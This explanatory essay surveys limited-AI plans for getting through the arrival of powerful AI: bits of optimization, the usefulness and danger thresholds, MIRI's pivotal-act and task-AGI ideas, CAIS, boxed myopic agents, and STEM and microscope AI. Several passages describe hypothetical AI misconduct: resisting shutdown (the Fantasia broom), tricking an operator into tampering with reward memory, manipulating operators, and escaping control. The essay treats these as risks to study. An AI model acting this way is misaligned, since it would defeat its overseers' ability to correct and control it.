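# How Much Optimization Limited-AI Plans for the AI Transition Assume

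## What limited-AI plans are and how to ask how much optimization they need

A limited-AI plan is a proposal for getting safely through the arrival of very powerful AI using systems well short of superintelligence, which is AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Some plans use AI as a research assistant, and others use it to secure computer networks or help governments negotiate. A few use hardly any AI, and instead have people halt or cap its development, or first find ways to make themselves smarter.

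These plans are appealing because nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence reliably pursue what its developers intend, a problem researchers call *alignment*. A *misaligned* AI pursues something else, and could do enormous harm if it were strong enough. An AI is *passively safe* if it is too weak to cause a catastrophe even when misaligned. If passively safe AI can do the work that ends the danger, developers don't need to align anything stronger first, but that work may be too hard for it.

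### The problem the plans address

If one company builds only passively safe AI, its restraint does not stop a less careful company or a government from building something stronger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early centre of research on AI risk, made this point in the essay *AGI Ruin*. A sponge is passively safe, Yudkowsky wrote, but building one does not prevent a competitor from destroying the world six months later. Even if all the powerful developers held back together, they would only buy time, because weaker and weaker actors would become able to build the dangerous system unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped everywhere.

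Yudkowsky supposed that five other actors would reach that point two years after the first. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described a tighter race in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with American companies rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic had just delayed the pretraining of its next model (the first main stage of training) by at least six weeks. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had modelled the effect of this delay. The group estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic continued its other research during the delay, so the estimate covers only a partial pause.

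Neither Lifland nor Amodei relies on one company's caution alone. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is nowhere near that long, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and wants legislation that would slow the pace.

A limited-AI plan therefore has to change what other developers are able or willing to do, or discover how to build strong AI safely before someone builds it unsafely. Either would be a very large task, and the plans differ in how much of it they give to AI.

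### Counting optimization in bits

*Optimization* means searching among possible plans, designs or actions for ones that score well on some aim. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way of putting a number on it. The calculation needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best. It also needs a baseline, which gives the probability of each outcome when no optimizer is at work. Add up the baseline probabilities of every outcome at least as good as the one achieved, and call the total *p*. Then

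bits of optimization = log₂(1/*p*)

A result that the baseline reaches one time in 2^k takes k bits of optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such formulas, gives the example of someone who achieves the second best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight outcomes are at least that good, so *p* is one quarter and the result takes two bits. A one-in-a-million result takes about 20 bits. Each additional bit halves *p*, and the bits for independent parts of a result add up.

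The *required optimization* of a task is the least optimization anyone can use and still do the task. It matters for limited-AI plans because a task that requires more optimization will usually need a stronger AI, which is more dangerous if it is misaligned.

### A project with 20 steps

Suppose a project has 20 steps, all of which have to come out right. A random attempt at any one step succeeds one time in eight, so getting a step right takes three bits of optimization. Someone who guesses all 20 steps at once, and learns only at the end whether the project works, succeeds one time in 8^20, which is 2^60 or about 10^18, so the project takes 60 bits. If they can test each step before starting the next, each step takes eight attempts on average and the whole project takes about 160.

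There are cases in between. In the table, an attempt is one go at everything that lies between two checks.

| When a check is possible | Bits between checks | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 60 | about 10^18 |
| After every 10 steps | 30 | about 2.1 billion |
| After every 5 steps | 15 | about 131,000 |
| After every step | 3 | 160 |

The finished project is the same in every row, and random guessing without checks is equally unlikely to produce it. The rows differ in how much the worker has to get right between checks. A worker with no skill will finish if someone checks every step, because someone catches each wrong choice before the next step. With a single check at the end, the worker needs either an astronomical number of attempts or the skill to make 20 correct choices unaided. So how much optimization a task requires of the AI depends on whether people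 can divide the task and check its parts.

The idea is much older than the debate about AI. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) imagined a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Opening it by blind search takes fifty billion billion tries on average. If the lock is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to 500. Simon also described two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One has to start a watch over whenever he is interrupted. The other builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so he loses little work. If an interruption comes once in every hundred parts, the first watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. Simon wrote that in problem solving, partial results that people can recognize as progress play the role of stable subassemblies.

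Simon thought that nature is full of things that divide in this way, since complex forms built from stable parts are the ones that have time to evolve. This somewhat supports plans that split up a hard task, but less than it may seem, because the argument explains why things that already exist tend to have separable parts. An unsolved problem hasn't gone through that selection, so it may not divide as well.

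The example also assumes that checks never err. Suppose a check passes all good work but also passes one bad attempt in a hundred. About 93% of the accepted steps are then correct, and all 20 steps are correct in roughly one project in four. If the check passes one bad attempt in ten, all 20 are correct in only about one project in 40,000. The failed projects would have passed every check too, so nobody could tell from the record which projects were sound.

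Real checks can be worse than that. *Crisp tasks* have clear tests of success, as when a computer program verifies a mathematical proof. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) is about *fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. It argues that alignment research involves many fuzzy tasks, so the output of AI research agents would contain systematic errors that nobody detects, even if the agents were not trying to deceive anyone. A second reviewer helps little if both reviewers miss the same errors. The paper adds that people could combine correct pieces of research wrongly and end up overconfident about safety. In the 20-step project, combining the pieces would be a 21st step that has no test.

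### What the number of bits leaves out

Yudkowsky accepted that nobody can calculate exact figures for the vast majority of real problems. Bits are useful here mainly for comparing tasks and seeing what makes a task easier.

The baseline is also a choice. If the random guesser in the example is replaced with a trained worker who gets each step right half the time, the same project takes 20 bits instead of 60. Yudkowsky described a version of this effect in human judgement, where a solution that looks obvious to a person seems to need hardly any optimization, although a chimpanzee might find it very hard. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and the number of bits doesn't mean much unless the baseline reflects such facts. For limited-AI plans, a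 sensible baseline is what people can already do with the tools they have. This baseline moves as the tools improve, so the same task can come to require less optimization from a new AI.

The formula also leaves out effort. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected early on that it doesn't include the number of trials. In the 20-step project, 160 easy attempts with checks produce the same 60-bit result as one inspired guess. An AI that could make the inspired guess would be far more formidable than one that could only make the easy attempts.

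Two AIs can also do the same number of bits of optimization but pose very different dangers. An AI that finds a one-in-a-million chess move and an AI that finds a one-in-a-million way of talking a guard into opening a door have each done about 20 bits. *Minimality principle*, an entry in the online alignment reference Arbital, recommends that the first sufficiently advanced AI carry out the plan that needs the least dangerous thinking, which may not be the plan whose actions look mildest. It treats a search for strategies across every possible domain as a dangerous event that should be rare and visible to the programmers, and prefers that routine operations search within a single domain. Presumably this is because an AI that looks everywhere for ways to finish an engineering job may find ways that involve deceiving people or taking over their computers.

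### The usefulness threshold, the danger threshold and the sweet spot

Nobody can calculate how many bits of optimization a real plan needs, so most people in the debate use a cruder measure, the AI's general level of ability. A plan's *usefulness threshold* is the level at which the plan starts to work. The *danger threshold* is the level at which a misaligned AI could disempower humanity despite the countermeasures in place.

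In a 2025 essay on using AI labour to make AI safer, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the range between the two thresholds the *sweet spot*. AI systems in this range are capable enough to radically improve our ability to make AI safe, judge how risky it is, or restrain its growth, but they have no realistic option of disempowering humanity.

Carlsmith allows that the sweet spot may not exist, because AI might become dangerous at the same level at which it becomes useful, or earlier. The sweet spot might also be so narrow that developers pass through it before they can use it. Or they might stay in it for some time and still fail to get useful work out of the systems.

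Neither threshold is fixed. AI might be able to help with coordination before it can help with alignment research, for instance, in which case the two uses would have different sweet spots. Better countermeasures raise the danger threshold, and AI can help build them. This is one reason Carlsmith thinks a limited amount of restraint may do the most good inside the sweet spot, where AI can help a lot during the extra time. He concedes that a promise to race ahead and brake at the last moment is hard to believe.

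In comments under the essay, the researcher John Wentworth accepted a single scale of capability as reasonable in a toy model, though obviously an oversimplification. He objected more to drawing a single line for what is safe. He argued that the most capable AI a company could safely run if it did everything right may be very different from the most capable one it could safely run given how companies really behave. Each developer also has its own line, he said, and humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he had mentioned several of these complications earlier in the series and had deliberately kept the picture simple.

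The single scale also leaves out differences between abilities that matter for a particular plan. An AI that is excellent at proving theorems but poor at manipulating people might be above the usefulness threshold for one plan and still below the danger threshold, while another AI with the same average ability might be dangerous and useless for that plan. So it makes more sense to ask which abilities a plan needs, and whether they tend to come with the ones that would let an AI take over.

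### Three forms of the pessimistic answer

The pessimistic answer is that the tasks which would end the danger need dangerous amounts of optimization. It comes in three forms, each of which includes the one before it:

- Weak: no single task performed by an AI ends the danger unless the AI doing it would be dangerous if misaligned.
- Middle: in addition, many small contributions from passively safe AI do not end the danger either.
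- Strong: in addition, people as they are now could not solve alignment even with much more time.

Yudkowsky states the weak form in *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's site: "There are no pivotal weak uses." A *pivotal act* is a single action that decisively improves the chance of surviving advanced AI, usually by stopping anyone from building a misaligned one. Someone can accept the weak form and still expect developers to align the AI that performs the pivotal act, because the weak form doesn't imply that a strong AI would be misaligned.

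It also leaves room for what Carlsmith calls a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts", in which many actions by different people and AI systems improve the situation and none is decisive. According to the middle form, this would not work, and that claim needs its own argument. In the 20-step project, no single three-bit step completes the work, but all 20 do if someone can test each one and fit them together. A defender of the middle form has to show that the real task cannot be split up this way, that nobody could check the pieces well enough, or that there would not be enough time.

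The strong form goes further and rules out a plan in which ordinary human researchers work on alignment during a long halt. Carlsmith attributes roughly this position to MIRI's leadership as of early 2024. On this view, humanity should first enhance its own intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter people who result, probably with a sustained global pause in the meantime. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky is more cautious, writing that none of the difficulties is impossible for "merely human science and engineering", given 100 years and unlimited retries. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the strong form allows people more time, but time by itself does not give them safe retries on a system that could kill everyone the first time it fails.

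### Three questions for every plan

To see how these claims apply to each plan, we can ask what the AI must do, which step is hardest, and who can check the result.

The answer to the first question has to be a task, because nobody can estimate how much optimization a purpose such as "help with safety" needs. A task such as "write software that attackers cannot break into, with a proof that it has this property" is specific enough to discuss.

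The hardest step can take more attempts than all the others combined. If one step of the 20-step project succeeds one time in 2^30 instead of one time in eight, the average number of attempts rises from 160 to about a billion, even with a check after every step. Nearly all of those attempts go into that one step. In the software example, the hardest part might be writing the proof. It might equally be deciding what "cannot break into" should mean, or getting the owners of old systems to replace them. A better AI programmer would help little with either of those last two.

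A short computer program can verify the proof, even if the AI that wrote it is misaligned and much better at mathematics than any person. No such program can confirm that the proven property is the one people needed, or that a new AI is safe to release. Human experts can judge those questions, but they may disagree or share a mistake. If another AI judges them instead, someone needs grounds for trusting that AI.

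## 2015 to 2017: One limited AI for one decisive task

Yudkowsky and MIRI developed the first systematic limited-AI plan between about 2015 and 2017. Yudkowsky described its parts in entries on Arbital, and MIRI (2017) explained in a fundraising post how they fit together. Developers would build one AI, have it do one job that removes the immediate danger, and leave every harder question until afterwards. They would limit what the AI was for and how hard it searched for solutions. It would still have to be very capable, because the proposed jobs included inventing nanotechnology that builds things molecule by molecule.

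### An AI for bounded tasks

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can handle about as wide a range of problems as people can. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* contrasts a *Sovereign*, which pursues long-term goals on its own, with a *task-directed AGI*, which follows orders from people and can complete each one with a bounded amount of effort and resources. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote that MIRI and related organisations had recently become more interested in sponsoring work on task-directed systems.

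A Sovereign would need a complete account of what people value because it decides for itself what to do, while a task-directed AGI needs only an adequate description of one job done safely. The task-directed AGI can also ask its users when an order is ambiguous, and it needs no more power than the job takes. Arbital suggests that these differences might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

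It stays so hard partly because a limited goal does not limit the search for ways to achieve it. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, illustrated this in a talk at Google, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, with the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia*. The broom scores one point if a cauldron is full and nothing if it is empty, so it gains nothing by overfilling it. But a broom that chooses whatever actions maximize its expected score will use any spare resources to become more certain that the cauldron is full, even if it is already 99.9% sure. For example, it will fetch more water in case there is a leak. It also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

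Suppose one plan in a thousand fills the cauldron with 99.9% certainty, and one in a billion with 99.9999% certainty. Finding the first kind takes about 10 bits of optimization, and finding the second takes about 30. The extra 20 bits benefit the user very little, and the longer search is more likely to turn up a plan that disables the off switch. MIRI therefore wanted AI that stops at a good enough plan. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI that paints one car pink when asked to, and then stops. Nobody knew how to build this. Soares could not say how to make a smarter-than-human AI put a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects, even given an arbitrarily large computer.

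The researcher Vanessa Kosoy doubts that an AI is easier to align when its task is bounded. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), Kosoy argued that the phrase "undesirable side effects" hides a lot of complexity, whereas the goals of a given agent may have a short mathematical description. If so, working out what people want in general might be easier for an AI than serving a strawberry harmlessly. Yudkowsky answered that developers would have to infer what people want in extreme situations from data gathered while the AI was still weak enough to be safe.

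That difficulty seems to apply to unfamiliar side effects too. To get around it, Yudkowsky proposed in comments on the Arbital entry that the AI avoid all unnecessary effects and report the large ones it expects. The AI would then not need to know which effects people mind, though he expected even this approach to be much harder than it sounds.

In the same comments, the researcher Paul Christiano objected to making an AI wait for orders. He argued that if people have to make every medium- or long-term decision, the AI will soon be at a great disadvantage, especially once people need advice from other AI systems to decide. He preferred an AI that predicts what its users would tell it to do, and thought its wrong predictions would mostly do little harm. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI might seek out a proposal that would kill people but that they would approve by mistake. Christiano's version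 would be faster, but as in the 20-step project, people would check the AI less, so it would have to get more right on its own.

### What counts as a pivotal act

Restricting an AI to one task helps only if the task changes the situation for everyone. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Researchers originally used "pivotal" for catastrophes as well, but by late 2021 they used it only for good events.

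The most detailed example involves *uploading*, which means scanning a person's brain and running it as a computer program. An AI uploads fifty researchers and runs them 10,000 times faster than normal. This does not save the world by itself, since the researchers still have to solve alignment and might fail. But they are no longer in an equal-speed race with everyone else. If their project is six months ahead of its nearest competitor, each of them has 5,000 years to work and check for mistakes before the competitor catches up. (Experiments in the outside world would still take as long as before.)

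Arbital sorts other events as follows:

- Potential pivotal acts include making people smarter, to the point where the best of them are clearly smarter than anyone is today. An AI might also prevent all hostile superintelligences from arising, at least for a time, or design nanotechnology that leads directly to one of these results.
- Borderline cases include a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies, and a widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120.
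- Events that are not pivotal include curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market, and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. Another is a very expensive treatment that adds the equivalent of five IQ points and doesn't work reliably on people who are already very smart.

The entry shows how large the change must be by comparing AI development to dealing cards until an ace turns up. A red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well, and a black ace is one that doesn't. A card that raises the share of red aces in the deck from 10% to 90% is pivotal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, because the game goes on as before.

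Yudkowsky deliberately kept the definition strict. Almost any project can claim some effect on the far future through a long chain of causes, and researchers are tempted to make such claims for work they already know how to do. A paper on self-driving cars and unemployment might help the economy, which might make countries friendlier, which might slow an arms race. The objection on Arbital is that such a project is only one small influence among very many. Uploading is different because there would be no uploads without the AI.

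This argument is good against small contributions but weaker against large ones. If AI systems did nearly all of the world's alignment research, for example, their work might count as pivotal by the same reasoning that makes the uploads count, even though no single result was decisive.

### The plan that needs the least dangerous thinking

If there are several possible pivotal acts, the minimality principle is to choose the one that needs the least dangerous thinking from the AI. According to Arbital, this is because a slightly more powerful AI is slightly more dangerous in this situation. The first AGI should therefore do only what is needed to prevent the next ones from destroying the world six months later.

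The uploading example shows how following the minimality principle can differ from picking the mildest-looking actions. Its AI is a *behaviorist genie*, a task-directed AGI that understands the material world very well but does not model human minds in any detail. Persuading every government to sign a treaty looks much gentler than releasing nanotechnology to scan brains, but it would require detailed models of how people think and what moves them, and the AI would need the same models to manipulate its operators. The brain scanner might therefore be the safer choice under the principle.

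It is harder to tell whether developers could build an AI with that mixture of abilities. Arbital's *Limited AGI* points out that an AGI doesn't have separate handmade modules for thinking about cars and planes. Both abilities come from the same general machinery, so developers can't simply set one high and the other low. The entry recommends designing the AI so that it never starts a dangerous search, rather than letting the search run and relying on it to return a harmless answer.

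### The theorem-proving oracle

The obvious way to make an AI safer is to restrict its output. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* takes this idea to its limit in a dialogue between two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions. Bob objects that it might pursue something else if its makers get its goals wrong, so Alice adds one restriction after another. She seals it in a chamber on the Moon, inside three layers of simulation, and tells it nothing about people. She also limits its answers to a few bits and controls when they arrive.

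Even then, Bob would not trust the AI to say which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger, because a misaligned AI could use its answer to steer the future towards a hostile AI. In Alice's last version, people choose a theorem in advance and the AI tries to prove it from the standard axioms of set theory. A simple program checks the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the machine, so no person sees the proof.

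Bob agrees that this "might actually work", but calls it useless. Alice suggests that it could take mathematics further than people could in two hundred years. Bob replies that MIRI has almost never known exactly which theorem it needed. The oracle would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but MIRI's own only a week or a month ahead, because most of its work is thinking up the theorems. If the oracle also suggested the theorems, it would have many ways to slip something harmful into the design of future AI.

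The oracle shows that strong optimization can be fairly safe when the question is fixed beforehand and the answer is easy to verify. If only one candidate proof in 2^1000 is valid, finding it takes 1,000 bits of optimization, far more than most plans for taking over the world seem to need. But users receive only one bit, and a program they can trust has checked it.

Bob may also underrate what people could do with the oracle. A commenter on the Arbital entry compared it to a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a long list of logical conditions can all hold at once. People could ask whether a solution exists that starts with a 1, then continue digit by digit until the yes-or-no answers gave them a complete design. This would work for any design whose requirements they can write down precisely, but nobody knows how to do that for an aligned AI. Another safety problem raised in the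 comments is that an AI that can decline to answer some questions can still influence the result.

### MIRI's reasoning backwards from a good future

In its 2017 post, MIRI started from a good long-run future and asked at each stage what would most likely have come before it. This gave eight steps, from last to first:

1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future is and brings it about.
2. Before that, it has a stable period in which to gain the knowledge it needs, perhaps including how to align fully autonomous AGI.
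3. Before the stable period can begin, someone ends the "acute risk period", in which AGI could cause an existential catastrophe.
4. They end it with some new technology that reduces the risk.
5. A task-directed AGI develops that technology by automating a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks.
6. Developers build this "minimal aligned AGI" with the bare minimum of abilities for ending the acute risk period.
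7. They succeed because their project has a technical lead, strong security and trustworthy leadership, and because they understand how their system solves problems.
8. Years earlier, leading developers chose approaches to AGI that are comparatively easy to understand and align.

Some readers took this for MIRI's own plan to build an AGI. A follow-up post, *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, explained that the steps were what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well. MIRI's part was research to help with step 8. MIRI did not believe that any project yet met all the conditions in step 7.

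MIRI used "minimal aligned AGI" to mean an aligned AGI with minimal abilities. Other readers misread it as "minimally aligned AGI", and thought MIRI was advising developers to do a little safety work and then deploy the system. MIRI actually wanted developers to make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and keep its abilities to a minimum, because each extra ability has to be aligned too and can fail in new ways.

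A reader then asked whether developers could leave one safety problem unsolved and keep the system well below the scale at which they expected the problem to appear. The answer was that anyone who has to rely heavily on this with their first AGI is probably "in a really bad state". A good design should fail safely even if the system turns out much smarter than intended. So MIRI did not treat limited capability as a substitute for alignment, as plans that rely on passively safe AI do.

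Step 4 is the vaguest part. MIRI wrote that several plausible technologies could end the acute risk period, but didn't name them. When a reader of the follow-up post asked for more detail, the reply was that MIRI had repeatedly failed to put its thoughts on such topics into words it felt comfortable publishing. The required optimization depends on the technology, so the lack of detail makes it hard to judge.

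### How strong a minimal AI would be

Arbital's examples give a rough idea of how capable the AI must be. Uploading people requires a machine that can scan a living or preserved brain in enough detail, and software that can run the emulated mind without driving it insane. Nanotechnology requires inventing a whole branch of engineering. An AI that can do either needs general scientific ability at least equal to that of the best human teams, because it must form theories about the physical world, design experiments and build new tools.

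Two people at MIRI tried to quantify this in an unpublished draft from 2017. They imagined fifty copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, split into five teams with plenty of laboratory staff and no AI better than that of 2017. They gave these teams a 50% chance of developing, within 25 years, nanotechnology advanced enough to give its owner a decisive advantage. They described the figures as rough and intuitive, not based on a formal model.

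If the guess is anywhere near right, the task needs about 1,250 person-years of thought, none of it beyond the best human minds. The fifty von Neumanns would take 25 years, and competitors would not allow that much time. An AI that worked as well as they did and 100 times as fast would finish in three months, if the laboratory work could keep up. Researchers could also check many of the steps by testing whether a molecular machine works. The required optimization could then come in pieces roughly as large as a human could supply.

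That is only somewhat reassuring, because an AI with this ability could probably use it to build weapons or escape human control, and testing whether a machine works doesn't show what else it does. So MIRI's minimal AI would be extremely strong by any ordinary standard, and probably above the danger threshold if misaligned. The plan already fits Yudkowsky's later, explicit claim that no weak AI can perform a pivotal act.

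### Whether the first AI should have to stop the others

One critic of the minimality principle objected to the requirement that the first AGI prevent others from destroying the world. The critic argued that a minimal AGI should be meaningfully aligned with humanity and otherwise as harmless as possible, whether or not it can stop anyone. Its makers would learn from it how to build a stronger one. The critic also warned that an AI built to act decisively and then shut down might not shut down soon enough, and that its intervention would anger everyone else. Its makers would be tempted to use it again to protect themselves, and could end up ruling by force. Rivals who saw this coming would hurry to act first.

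Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* concedes part of this objection by listing moral hazard as the obvious disadvantage of such a system, because the system tempts its users for as long as they have it. But the objection is strongest against pivotal acts that involve force. Uploading researchers does not interfere with anyone else's project, although people might still fear what the researchers would do with their lead.

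The alternative also has a weakness, since harmlessness is easy to achieve if usefulness doesn't matter. Arbital gives the example of a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, which is perfectly safe but can't be used for any pivotal act. The critic's AI would be more useful than the rock because its makers could learn from it, but they would need time to apply what they learned. It is probably the better choice if competitors are ten years behind, but if they are six months behind, its makers need some other way to gain time, such as an international agreement. MIRI itself later turned from pivotal acts performed by AI to calling for a halt.

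## From 2019: Plans that limit the kind of AI, not its strength

MIRI wanted the first AGI to have only the abilities needed for one decisive job, though these were still enormous. From 2019 other researchers proposed systems that could have any level of skill, as long as they lacked something that a takeover requires. Some would have no goals beyond the current task. Others would know nothing about people, or would never act on what they knew. If skill and dangerous aims can be separated, an AI could safely be given a task that requires a great deal of optimization.

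### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer who had earlier popularized the idea of nanotechnology, made the broadest of these proposals. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) described a future of Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). A service does a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing an engine part, with bounded resources and time, whereas an *agent* pursues goals by acting in the world over a longer period. The services would eventually cover everything people want done, including developing new services, so nobody would need one system that can do everything.

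Someone who wanted a new service would describe it in ordinary language. Development services would interpret the request, ask about anything unclear, suggest designs, and build and test the product. Other services would monitor it in use. AI would also speed up AI research, but through separate tools spread over many projects, so no system would have to rewrite itself. Drexler thinks basic research on better algorithms could run quickly with little human guidance. People would concentrate on applications, where their guidance helps make the product do what they want.

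Drexler puts no limit on how hard the services optimize. He argues that strong optimization makes a system safer if its objective is bounded and penalizes resource use and side effects. For example, a competitive race car can't carry a load of passengers, because its designers removed whatever doesn't help it win races.

Suppose developers score translation systems by quality minus a penalty for computing. A route-planning module adds five points to the penalty and nothing to the quality, so the harder the developers search for a high score, the more reliably they will exclude it. A general ability to work out what people want might add 20 points to the quality for the same penalty, so a harder search will keep it. Drexler accepts that a translator could use deep knowledge of psychology, history and engineering, and expects optimization to direct all of it towards translating. His argument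 works well for ruling out useless abilities, but less well for ruling out abilities that help with the task and would also be dangerous elsewhere.

Large language models have made this weakness more important. Drexler gave theorem-proving as an example of an ability that a vision system would reliably lack, but a single model now interprets images, proves theorems and translates. He has since said that the technology diverged far from what he had anticipated, though he thinks his general picture still fits. That view has some support, since companies do use one model for millions of short, separate tasks.

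Some of his proposed controls don't require anyone to understand the inside of a system. Developers can withhold information that a system doesn't need and watch which other services it uses. For example, a system that organizes food production has ordinary reasons to consult services for cooking and delivery, but a request for help synthesizing neurotoxins should trigger a warning.

The hardest step may be combining the services. A large project needs someone to choose the subtasks and put the results together, and if AI does this too, the whole system starts to look like an agent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists large collectives of AI systems among four possible routes to superintelligence. Drexler argues that a system made of many agents need not behave like a single agent, but says the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need further study.

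### An AI with nothing to gain outside its room

Drexler's plan depends on the AI's aims really being bounded. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, tried to prove that they would be for one design, called Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI). It uses *reinforcement learning*, in which an AI learns to choose actions that earn rewards. An AI that tries to maximize its reward over its whole lifetime has a reason to take control of whatever supplies the reward, and to stop people from interfering. BoMAI removes that reason by combining a sealed room with a short horizon:

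1. An operator enters the room, the door locks, and an *episode* begins.
2. The AI prints text on a screen. The operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1.
3. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the AI receives zero reward for every remaining step, and only then does the door open.
4. The operator leaves with whatever the AI has written.

The AI chooses its actions to maximize only the current episode's reward. By the time its words can affect the outside world, the operator has already given all the reward for that episode, so power outside the room is useless to the AI.

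In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, and this happens more often when the AI expects to learn a lot from it. Cohen and colleagues proved that the mentor takes over less and less often, and that the AI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better than the mentor. With enough cancer data from the operator, for example, it might propose groundbreaking research even if the mentor knew little about the subject.

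The argument has a gap, because the AI has to learn where its rewards come from. Each reward ends up as a number in the computer's memory. The AI might conclude that the stored number is what counts, and then trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the AI's experience fits this theory as well as the correct one.

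To deal with this, Cohen and colleagues make the AI favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that uses ℓ cells of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, a theory that needs 20 extra cells starts with about a millionth of the weight. Keeping track of the outside world during an episode should take extra memory, so theories in which the AI could gain by influencing that world should start with less weight. According to the theorem, as β approaches zero, the probability that the AI eventually settles permanently on harmless theories approaches one.

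The theorem assumes that every accurate but dangerous theory needs more memory than the true one. The evidence for this is thin. Cohen and colleagues found that, among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard of learning tasks, those in larger environments used more memory. The theorem also gives no date by which the AI becomes harmless. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the AI will learn that opening the door ends its rewards long before it knows enough about the outside to plan anything there. A harsher memory penalty also has a drawback, because it gives the true theory a lower starting weight, which raises the paper's upper limit on how much the AI needs its mentor. Nobody could run the algorithm, because it has to consider an astronomical number of possible worlds.

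Inside the room, the AI still optimizes strongly for the operator's good opinion. Suppose one proposal in a million is both correct and convincing, and one in a thousand is convincing but wrong. A search for convincing proposals will find about a thousand wrong ones for every correct one, and a longer search doesn't improve the ratio. Cohen and colleagues accept that the AI has an incentive to be convincing, and that this favours correct answers only as far as the operator can recognize them. They suggest asking the AI in the next episode for the best argument against its proposal, so that operators gradually become better judges.

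They don't consider this kind of deception dangerous, because an unambitious AI leaves its makers free to try again. That seems right when the result is a failed cancer treatment. But a convincing wrong answer about how to build a much stronger AI could be catastrophic, even if the AI that gave it had no goals beyond the room.

### Science without people, and knowledge without action

Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, described two other limits in *An Overview of 11 Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (2020). In one, *STEM AI*, the system learns only from abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and developers check that it isn't modeling anything else. Like Arbital's behaviorist genie, it would have too little information about human minds to manipulate people easily, but it could still search very hard for a new material or a molecular machine.

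Some evidence suggests that narrow scientific skill of this kind is possible. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from protein sequences and structures, and it far exceeded earlier methods without any information about people. But it works on only one kind of problem, while general models learn much of their science from text that is full of information about the people who wrote it. Medicine is also harder to separate from people than mathematics is. A design can be dangerous even when nobody intends to deceive, because a search for molecules that affect the nervous system can find poisons as well as drugs.

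*Microscope AI* goes further and never lets the model act. Developers train a model to predict some body of data, then examine its internal workings to find out what it has learned. People use that knowledge to make their own decisions. Hubinger had introduced the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), his account of the views of a leading researcher in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. In Hubinger's version, developers also check that the model isn't searching for plans of its own, because a model that never takes the effects of its output into account has no incentive to manipulate the reader.

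Training still involves strong optimization, because it searches an enormous number of possible networks for one that predicts well. People then do the remaining optimization using what the model has learned. For example, if a model's knowledge narrows a search from a trillion candidate drugs to a thousand, it supplies about 30 bits of optimization, and chemists must supply the last 10 by experiment. The hardest step is extracting the model's knowledge in a form that people can understand.

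Lisa Schut and colleagues did this on a small scale in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing itself, and taught them to four grandmasters through example positions. The grandmasters then did better on new positions of the same kind. The study had only four players, and learning a game with exact rules is very different from learning new physics. But it shows that experts can learn from a network without it giving them advice in words.

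Interpretability researchers have moved away from seeking the complete understanding that microscope AI seems to need. Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to break a network into parts and describe how they work together, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems.

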